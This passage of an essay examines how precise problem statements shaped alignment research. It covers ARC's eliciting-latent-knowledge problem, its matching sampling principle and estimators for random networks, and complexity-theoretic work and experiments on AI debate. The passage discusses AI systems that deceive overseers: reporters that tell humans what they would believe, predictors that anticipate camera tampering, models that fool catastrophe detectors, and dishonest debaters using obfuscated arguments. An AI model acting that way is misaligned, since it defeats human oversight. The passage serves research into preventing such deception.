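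The definition has to come first when someone wants to prove that something is impossible, as Turing and Chouldechova did. Clairaut didn't need to start with one because he wanted the date of one comet's return, and astronomers could see whether he was right.

A reliable external check may matter more than precision for much ordinary progress. Clairaut could check his work against astronomical observations, Euler against numerical calculations, and Krizhevsky against a set of test photographs. Researchers studying defences against small image changes had an exact formula, but for years they tested those defences with weak attacks, and many did not work. The Italian geometers had no experiments and, in the end, no dependable proofs. These few cases only suggest that checks matter more, but it would explain why calculus and deep learning both got so far with so little theory.

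Any argument of this kind is vulnerable to selection bias. Imagine 200 equally promising fields, of which 100 adopt a precise problem statement early on. If ten fields in each half flourish, the statements made no difference. But a historian who looks for flourishing fields with precise statements will find ten, and the participants in each may well credit the statement. To learn whether the statements helped, the historian would also have to count the 90 fields that had one and didn't flourish, and the 100 that never had one, but few people write histories of such fields. For Shannon's definitions, the count should include the psychologists and economists who borrowed them in the 1950s, prompting "The Bandwagon", as well as the engineers.

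Hilbert's list is a slightly better sample, because he chose the problems before anyone knew how they would turn out. But he picked questions that already looked important and promising, and nobody made a matching list of vague ones for comparison. The examples of calculus, deep learning and image classifiers are no more representative, since they are well known because they count against the usual view. They show that a precise statement is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress, but we can't use them to estimate how much it improves a field's chances.

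## From eliciting latent knowledge to the matching sampling principle

Most accounts of a good problem statement come from people who already know that it worked. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley, has published several versions of its problem before anyone knows whether the work will succeed. In 2021, ARC asked how to train a model to report its latent knowledge. By 2025, it was asking how accurately an algorithm can estimate a network's average output without sampling. The later question is much more precise, but answering it would not by itself answer the original one.

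### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves, but the devices are too complicated for people to operate. The system uses a predictor, a model that takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video they rate highest.

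Some actions make the video look good without protecting the diamond, such as replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. The predictor can reliably predict the video in such a case only if something in its computation represents the tampering, so it contains information that people can't see. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows even when people could not detect a false report.

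An obvious approach is to attach a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions. Developers would train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. But at least two different reporters would fit this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. Here is how each would answer "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?":

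| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the top two rows, because people would label the bottom one wrongly. Both reporters therefore get a perfect score, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce. If people sometimes mislabel the data, the human simulator scores better, because it copies their mistakes.

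### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution by playing a game on paper. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which that method produces a bad reporter. The world can be unlikely but must be consistent. To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that the answer is plainly wrong, and that the model has the information to answer correctly. This restricts the game to simple questions about the outside world and avoids arguments about borderline cases.

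In their main test case, the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor's net might use one variable for each point in space to record what is there. The human net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator would search the points for the diamond and set the human net's variable to match.

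The builder's next three attempts were all ways to get better training data:

1. **Let a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened.** Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who only thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss it. The breaker replies that a reporter could check for all hundred. It would then do perfectly in training and still fail to report an attack based on physics that no human understands.
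2. **Use AI assistants to improve human understanding.** The breaker replies that training a network may be a much cheaper way to acquire knowledge than doing science that people can follow. The builder wants a method that costs only a little more than training the original system, so people might never catch up within the budget.
3. **Search directly for the change to the human net that gives the best predictions.** The breaker replies that the best net might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, so people could no longer use it to say where the diamond is.

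Christiano and colleagues concluded that better data would not be enough, and that developers would also need a way to favour the direct translator when both reporters give the same answers in training. They found counterexamples to their ideas for doing this too.

They insisted on the worst case because they feared that a method that works on human-level systems could fail soon afterwards, leaving little time to find another. They also thought that simple imagined cases would be quicker to work with than experiments. Cryptographers made a similar choice when they let the attacker pick the messages. But a training method that fails in some strange world might, like the simplex method, still work well in practice. Builder and breaker also have a weaker external check than cryptographers, who can give a proof by reduction, because the builder wins only when nobody can think of another counterexample.

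### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered at least $5,000 for an entry that withstood all the counterexamples on ARC's list, so that the breaker would need a new one. The entry did not have to solve ELK. An idea could win $50,000 if it was new to ARC and either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

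The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals. None won the largest prize on offer, but the center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

One family of entries started from a series of thefts in which a thief puts a screen showing a fake picture in front of the camera. The first screen takes one second to go up, and each later one is faster, until the last goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives the same answer every time. The human simulator answers "no" for the slow screens and switches to "yes" for the first one that nobody could see. The entrants therefore proposed to penalize any reporter whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state hardly changes. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the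 internal state but greatly changes its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change sharply.

ARC wrote that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. So the problem was clear enough for people outside ARC to arrive at the same ideas independently. The criteria for success were less clear. ARC awarded the prizes at its own discretion and admitted to making many fuzzy judgement calls. The counterexamples were also weaker than barrier results, because each was an informal argument against a family of methods, not a proof.

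### Explanations and coincidences

Later in 2022, ARC began to look for formal explanations of why a network behaves as it does. Suppose we found that the predicted video usually shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If a new video showed a diamond but this explanation did not apply, we could raise an alarm even if the video looked fine. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

A full proof of how a large network behaves is probably out of reach, so ARC wanted something weaker. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed to formalize the "presumption of independence", the habit of treating events as independent until someone points out a connection. For example, toss three coins $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and consider a circuit that outputs 1 if

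$$(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) \text{ and } (x_2 \text{ and } x_3)$$

are all heads. Each bracket is true a quarter of the time, so presuming independence gives $1/16$. The correct answer is $1/8$, because both brackets use $x_2$. An explanation that points out the shared coin corrects the estimate.

This can only work in general if surprising behaviour always has a reason that fits in a short explanation. ARC calls this belief the no-coincidence principle, and has turned one version of it into an exact conjecture about reversible circuits, which turn each input into a different output. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, state it as follows. Let $C$ be a random reversible circuit that turns $3n$ binary digits into $3n$ binary digits. Let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending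 in $n$ zeros. Then there is a polynomial-time verifier $V(C, \pi)$ such that

- whenever $P(C)$ is true, $V$ accepts some explanation $\pi$;
- for 99% of random circuits, $V$ accepts no explanation at all.

The property is extremely rare. If $n = 10$, there are $2^{20}$ inputs that end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also does, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. If the outputs were independent, the chance of finding none would be about $e^{-1024}$, which is less than $10^{-400}$. So the verifier can wrongly accept almost 1% of circuits even though hardly any have the property, which makes its job much easier than checking a proof.

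If the conjecture is true, it would be some evidence that rare behaviour leaves a trace that interpretability researchers could find. If it is false, some circuits have the rare property for no reason that anyone can efficiently check, and Dunbar and Aaronson think we should then expect AI models to contain such circuits. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson is sceptical of the conjecture and suspects that when a circuit or network has such a property, the reason may usually be inscrutable. But he likes the question because we would learn something new about interpretability from either answer.

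### Asking the question about neural networks

Christiano originally asked about reversible circuits because random neural networks were awkward to handle, even though neural networks are what people want to understand. Dunbar and Aaronson set out to find which random networks the question makes sense for, without trying to answer it.

Many random networks give almost the same output for every input. This is a problem when asking whether some input makes every coordinate of the output negative, because the answer then depends on little more than one random vector, and there is no rare coincidence to explain. The question has to be about networks whose outputs for different inputs are nearly independent.

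Whether they are depends on the activation function $\sigma$, the simple nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its total input. Consider two inputs whose signals at some layer have correlation $k$. In a very wide network with suitably scaled random weights, the correlation at the next layer is

$$\mathcal{C}(k) = \frac{\sum_j a_j^2 \, j! \, k^j}{\sum_j a_j^2 \, j!},$$

where the $a_j$ are the coefficients of $\sigma$ when we write it as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials suited to the bell curve. The coefficient $a_0$ is the average of $\sigma(z)$ when $z$ follows a standard bell curve. If $a_0$ is not zero, then $\mathcal{C}(0)$ is above zero, and two unrelated inputs become correlated.

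The popular function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Its average is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4. Two inputs with correlation 0 reach 0.32 after one step, then 0.49, then 0.60, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1. If we subtract the average from ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43, then 0.36, and keeps falling towards 0. Dunbar and Aaronson proved that, in general, the outputs become nearly independent exactly when $\sigma$ is nonlinear and has average zero. The common function tanh meets both conditions.

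Their proof relies on an approximation for wide networks, and the width may have to grow exponentially with the depth. The new conjecture is also sensitive to how it is stated. The version in their paper uses $n$ binary inputs and $n$ outputs, and $P(C)$ is the property that no input makes all the outputs negative. Each of the $2^n$ possible inputs has a $2^{-n}$ chance of making all the outputs negative, so the expected number of such inputs is one. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of networks would then have the property, and no verifier could accept all of those while rejecting 99% of networks. Aaronson's talk uses $2n$ binary inputs, which makes the property rare again.

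### Competing with sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more specific goal. Suppose developers have a program that inspects a model's output and labels it catastrophic or not. They want to know how often the model's outputs are catastrophic, and to train it to produce such outputs less often. Running the model on random inputs and counting the catastrophic outputs takes far too long if they are very rare.

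The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how an explanation could help. Suppose we discover that the program reports a catastrophe only when three conditions are all true, that the conditions are independent, and that each is true for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

We would need about $10^{18}$ samples to observe even one case directly. If we instead estimate each of the three conditions separately, we need about a million samples for each, or 3 million in all. This second estimate depends on the explanation being right. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

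ARC's general conjecture, the matching sampling principle (MSP), concerns estimating the average output of a network $M_\theta$, with architecture $M$ and parameters $\theta$, over random inputs $x$. Averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random runs gives an expected squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the output. For example, if a network outputs 0 or 1 equally often, 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.005. In the first version of the MSP, ARC proposed that for every $\theta$ there is a short explanation $\pi$ from which some estimator can estimate the average at least as accurately in about the same time, without inferring it from samples.

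This version of the definition was too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could contain the average output and the estimator could copy it. The definition of sorting that accepts an empty list has the same flaw.

ARC repaired it by giving the network a second input $c$, called the context, and asking for the average over $x$ once a random $c$ has been fixed. The explanation can't depend on $c$. If $c$ has 100 binary digits, there are about $10^{30}$ different averages, far too many to list in a short explanation. The MSP now states that for every architecture $M$ there is an estimator $G$, and for every $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ of length at most $O(|\theta|)$, such that for every $\varepsilon > 0$:

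1. $G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon)$ runs in time $O\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\mathrm{Time}(M_\theta)\right)$.
2. On average over random contexts, its error is no worse than that of sampling:
$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big].$$
3. $G$ is mechanistic.

The error bound is an average over contexts because some contexts are too hard. The network might run $c$ as a program, and an explanation written without knowing $c$ can't help with the worst possible program.

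"Mechanistic" roughly means that the estimator works out the answer from the network's structure, without assuming that unseen cases resemble the ones it has checked. Suppose a network takes 20 binary digits as input, a rough calculation suggests that its average output is 0, and it then outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs we try. Sampling would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct the rough calculation only for those 100 inputs, out of about a million, and estimate 0.0001. If the network really does always output 1, ARC believes that there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator must be given that explanation to get the right answer.

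An example shows how such an estimator could keep up with sampling. ARC describes a circuit with 100 binary inputs that outputs 1 on 49% of input settings, where a rough calculation suggests 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. Suppose the reason is that only the first ten inputs matter, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 settings give a 1. Once the explanation identifies those inputs, the estimator can run the circuit once for each setting and get the exact answer. With only 512 runs, its error is not much smaller than that of sampling. This is why ARC claims only to match sampling in general, although it hopes to do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

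An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has another version of the MSP in which, for every training algorithm, a second algorithm tracks the training and produces the explanation in a similar amount of time. If the two took equally long, the total computing time would double. The second algorithm tracks the training because studying only the finished network might not work. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a network's parameters were scrambled like this, studying them after training would be hopeless.

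### Results for random networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) solved the case of multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and random inputs from a standard bell curve. An MLP is a simple network in which each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs and applies an activation function. The estimator receives the weights of one particular network and has to estimate its average output.

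At the first layer this is easy and requires no samples. If a neuron has weights 3 and 4, its total input follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, and the average of ReLU is exactly $5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 1.99. At later layers the signals are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve, so the calculation becomes approximate. Wu and colleagues describe the signals by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the signals depart from a bell curve. The algorithm computes each layer's cumulants up to some order $K$ from those of the previous layer, and returns the mean at the end.

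Wu and colleagues proved that for a network of width $n$ and a fixed number of layers, the basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of $O(\varepsilon^2)$ in time $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$, the same as sampling. A version that stores the cumulants more compactly is faster by a factor of $n$, taking $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, when the target squared error is at most about $1/n^2$. Both results are averages over random weights and assume polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

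Their experiments used ReLU anyway. At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm did about 1,000 times better than sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times better with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. The error may grow as fast as $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, so doubling the depth at $K=4$ could make it 16 times larger. These comparisons count the arithmetic operations an efficient implementation would use. The current code spends most of its running time on minor operations that hardly affect that count.

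The algorithm was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events, which matter most for ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that the average output became the probability that a signal exceeds 3. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually include no such events.

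This result is a theorem that has also been tested, and ARC has since made such estimates the subject of a public contest. But it covers only part of the MSP. The random weights play the role of the context, and $\theta$ and $\pi$ are empty. The result shows that a mechanistic estimator can beat sampling on networks with no special structure, but it does not test whether short explanations exist for networks that have structure, as trained ones presumably do. When Wu and colleagues used the method to train a small network to imitate a random one, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the weights stopped being random.

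They still conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has access to how the parameters were chosen, though they admit this is bold. It would mean, for example, that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

### Did the new goal help?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported in a 2025 post that its conceptual and theoretical progress was faster than at any time since the post's author first interned there in 2022. The author credited this mostly to the more specific goal. Before the MSP, ARC had wanted good estimates but had no standard for "good enough". With the MSP, it could compare any method with sampling, by proof or by experiment.

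This is plausible, because a known benchmark helped coding theorists in the same way. But it is a group's judgement of its own work, in a post that also advertised jobs there. We can't tell how much the new goal contributed compared with other causes, such as several years of practice. Sampling is also a weaker benchmark than channel capacity because it is a rival method, not a limit, so beating it by a factor of 1,000 does not show how close an algorithm is to the best possible.

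Faster progress on the MSP would matter less if the MSP had drifted from the problem ARC started with. *Competing with sampling* assumes a program that can recognize a catastrophe. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than this program could learn to fool it, which is the same problem as in the vault example. Even an accurate estimate of how often the camera shows an empty pedestal would not reveal how often the diamond is gone. ARC hopes to address this with anomaly detection.

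The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the researcher Michael Winer's personal view that this is still far away. He writes that nobody has turned the hope behind anomaly detection into a well-defined conjecture, and that he can't begin to say how it would work. ARC has mostly put it aside for now. ARC also has no mathematical definition of the good behaviour it would train a model towards.

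Winer also concedes that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". This is a serious gap because ordinary sampling already satisfies the other two conditions of the MSP, so everything surprising in the conjecture depends on the undefined word. ARC replies that its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the statement to guide their work. That seems true in particular cases, such as the algorithm for random MLPs, which is clearly not a form of sampling. But nobody can prove or refute the MSP as a whole without a definition, and outsiders have to rely on ARC's judgement in unclear cases.

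David Matolcsi, a former member of ARC, doubts the whole plan and published a critique, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. Winer replies briefly that the critique appeared before most of the recent progress and doesn't cover much of what ARC now considers central. This reply is fair for the estimators but less convincing for the older parts of the plan, where Winer's own account leaves a lot of room for doubt. The plan requires ARC to detect structure as it forms during training and turn it into an explanation that improves the estimate. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He thinks good examples in simple models of computation would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".

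## Debate as a question in complexity theory

The Alignment Research Center's builder looked for a way to train a single model to report what it knows. Earlier, while at OpenAI, Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei had asked which answers a weak judge can verify with help from powerful systems that may lie. Researchers now call this problem scalable oversight. Complexity theorists had studied a version of it since the 1980s, without AI in mind.

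### Interactive proofs

For a problem in NP, a prover can convince us with a single written proof. In an interactive proof, we can also question the prover, choosing some of our questions at random. The prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie, while we have only polynomial time. We should accept true claims and almost always reject false ones.

Suppose a prover wants to convince us that three of the four ways to set $x$ and $y$ to 0 or 1 satisfy "$x$ or $y$". We turn the formula into the polynomial $g(x,y) = x + y - xy$, which is 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. The number of solutions is the sum of $g$ over the four settings.

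1. The prover sends us $h(x) = g(x,0) + g(x,1)$, which is $x+1$. We check that $h(0)+h(1)=3$.
2. We pick a random number, say 5, and ask her to prove that $h(5)=6$. She sends $g(5,y) = 5-4y$, and we check that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6.
3. We pick another random number, say 7, and work out $g(5,7) = -23$ ourselves. This matches $5 - 4 \times 7$, so we accept.

To claim four solutions, she would have to send a wrong line in step 1, such as $2x+1$. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so our random number would almost certainly leave her with another false claim to defend, here that $h(5)=11$. After the last round, we compute a value ourselves and catch her false claim. Checking a formula with 100 variables takes only 100 rounds, even though there are $2^{100}$ settings. By 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and colleagues, had extended this method to every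 problem in PSPACE. Interactive proofs can't handle any problem outside PSPACE, so theorists write the result as IP = PSPACE.

### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them compete. Both answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues said only experiments could show whether this holds in a particular setting.

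For the theory, they replaced the person with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$. If $H$ has to answer a question $q$ alone, it can handle only problems in P. If one debater can offer a solution for $H$ to check, it can handle NP. If a second debater can reply, the answer is "yes" when the first has a statement that survives every reply. With polynomially many turns, the answer is "yes" when

$$\exists x_0 \, \forall x_1 \, \exists x_2 \cdots \; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1.$$

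PSPACE consists of exactly the problems we can write in this form, so a suitable polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly.

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. At each step she has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where her count is wrong.

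| Range | Alice's claim | True number | Her split | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 + 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 51 |

Alice now has to claim that 51 is prime. The judge checks this one number, finds that $51 = 3 \times 17$, and declares Bob the winner. The judge's only other task is addition. A debate over the number of primes up to $2^{100}$ would take 100 rounds. If Alice had given the true count and stayed honest, Bob could not have won.

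A single prover can already reach PSPACE, but Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that this theorem applies only to tasks with exact mathematical definitions. A second debater may therefore still be needed for other tasks. Checking the formula above required evaluating it at $x=5$ and $y=7$, which we could do only because we had rewritten it as a polynomial. We can ask a lawyer whether a contract is fair with a certain clause ($x=1$) or without it ($x=0$), but not what she would think if $x$ were 5.

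Theorists model human judgement as an oracle that answers questions without revealing how. The debate theorem holds for every oracle, whereas IP = PSPACE fails for some. This generality makes the debate theorem relevant to human judges, although it is a drawback in arguments about P versus NP.

### Obfuscated arguments

The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They fixed several problems in the rules but could not fix one: a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

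They illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test shows it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose Alice claims it is prime because it has no factor below some number $X$ and none above it. Bob knows one of these statements is false, but he can't tell which without making progress on finding the factors. If Alice keeps halving the range, the debate takes about 1,000 rounds, and Bob has to guess correctly in every one.

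Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to work, because an honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. But as far as they could tell, they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they had studied. In these arguments, a dishonest debater keeps adding relevant claims that would help her case, each with about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. After many steps, she has probably relied on a false claim, but she doesn't know which one. The honest arguments looked much the same. Two of them had around 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be 99% sure about a single step to favour the honest side.

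The theorem was still correct, but its model of a debater fit real AI systems poorly. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, we can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own computing power.

### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues required the honest debater to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time. In return, they assumed that a sufficiently patient person could check the whole solution from a written argument of polynomial length. Alice writes out all $T$ steps of the argument, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. They proved that the debaters need about $T \log T$ time and that the judge consults human judgement a constant number of times, regardless of $T$. The proof also requires that debaters can question separate copies of each other,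 which makes it harder to keep a lie consistent.

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so another theorem in the paper treats human answers as random. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves one out and predicts that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters judge that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

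Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes that changing the probabilities of all human answers by at most $\delta$ changes the probability of the final answer by at most $K\delta$. The number of human answers then grows like $K^2$, so the method saves work only if $K$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. With the constants in the paper, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million ratings even for $K=1$, although a more careful analysis could probably reduce this number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also produced a computer-checked version of the proof.

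The main drawback is that Alice has to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be short in a form AI systems can follow but far too long to produce in steps that people can judge.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) went back to debates that explore only one branch of an argument, but no longer required Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains only if she is right. Human judgement settles the last round.

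Suppose Alice makes four subclaims and one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. Alice can't point to a mistake in these estimates without knowing which subclaim is false, so she gains almost nothing from hiding the false one.

The new assumption is that an honest argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose the claim is that most of 99 studies support a drug. If 66 do, 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, and $\rho$ is $66/17$, or about 4. If only 50 do, one mistake would overturn it, and $\rho$ is 50. For a proof with 99 steps that all have to be right, $\rho$ is 99.

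The theorem shows that an honest Alice can guarantee herself an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in a debate of depth $d$, if her argument is stable and she knows the answers to all its subclaims. If she gives wrong answers, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward from them close to zero. His strategy needs more computing power than Alice's, by a factor that grows like $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round. The factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the guarantee is of little practical use for 99 studies at once.

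The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even true ones. This makes debate less useful but does not let false answers through. In Barnes and Christiano's problem, honest arguments were often long chains that a few mistakes could ruin, so the protocol deals with the problem partly by giving up on such arguments.

The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and are now co-authors of the paper. Shoup had similarly found the gap in OAEP's proof.

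### Matching bounds for debate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice says which of her subclaims are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim to debate further.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 studies support the drug, when most do not. At least 17 of those 66 subclaims must then be false, so Bob finds a false one 26% of the time by picking at random. If the argument has five such levels, he reaches a false statement that the judge can check about once in a thousand debates. A few thousand debates are therefore enough to catch Alice, even though the full argument contains $99^5$, or about 9.5 billion, such statements.

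The new guarantee holds for every question, not just on average as in 2025. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas in the 2025 result Bob's best strategy depended on Alice's. Li and colleagues also proved that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs about $\rho^d$ queries, which matches the number their own protocol uses. This is also a kind of barrier result, because it means researchers will have to assume something about how people judge if they want to handle more sensitive arguments efficiently.

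The second debater may matter less than stability, meaning that a task's result stays the same if a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the human answers change. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. They designed proofs with a single prover for stable tasks; an earlier theorem rules out such proofs for tasks in general. In one version, the judge needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ human answers. Unlike debate, their method requires the whole computation to be fixed in advance, but both work by excluding arguments that depend on every detail.

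Exact definitions have also linked debate to older problems. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) defines a measure of how many bits of a debate a judge must read to decide correctly, and connects it to lower bounds on circuit size, which many researchers have pursued as a way to prove P ≠ NP.

### Experiments with judges

None of these theorems shows that real judges favour the truth. The 2018 paper included one small test, in which the judge was a program that recognized handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

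Later experiments used language. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the human judges could not. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on similar questions. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly and weaker models acting as judges answered 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without debate.

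The judges in these studies lacked access to a text rather than ability. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested weaker models as judges on tasks with no hidden text, such as mathematics. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned a side at random, but not consistently better than when they answered alone. The models in the 2024 experiments were much weaker than current ones.

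Newer evidence gives reasons for both hope and caution. Li and colleagues mention a 2025 project that trained models on mathematics at large scale using a method similar to debate, in which one model criticized a proof and another criticized the criticism. However, *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple oversight methods succeed. It concludes that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. This finding is about simple methods in general, so it may not apply fully to debate.

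### Does debate need a formal goal?

In a 2025 talk, Aaronson described an obvious difficulty with using theorems like IP = PSPACE for alignment. They apply only to formal statements, and nobody knows how to formalize "this AI will be nice and will do what I want". He asked whether formalizing it isn't 90% of the problem, though he still hopes this line of work will lead somewhere.

Debate's supporters can reply that they don't need to formalize what we want, because they can simply ask the judge. The raters in the caffeine example never have to define a methodological flaw, only to recognize one. This answers the objection well as it applies to IP = PSPACE, but it replaces "what we want" with "what people would conclude if they checked every step". *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explicitly makes a similar assumption, that our true preferences are a function that is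 hard for us to compute but easy for an AI, and no theorem can show that this describes our actual preferences.

The reply is weakest when judges make systematic errors. Suppose the judge in the earlier example thinks 51 is prime but is right about every other number up to 64. Alice can claim 19 primes and win every time, because the judge shares the only mistake in her list. The debate always gives the wrong answer, even though the judge is right about 98% of the numbers. Asking the same judge again would help if the errors were random, but it does not help here.

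This may be common in practice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research itself contains many tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists the reliability of judges among the questions it wants researchers to study.

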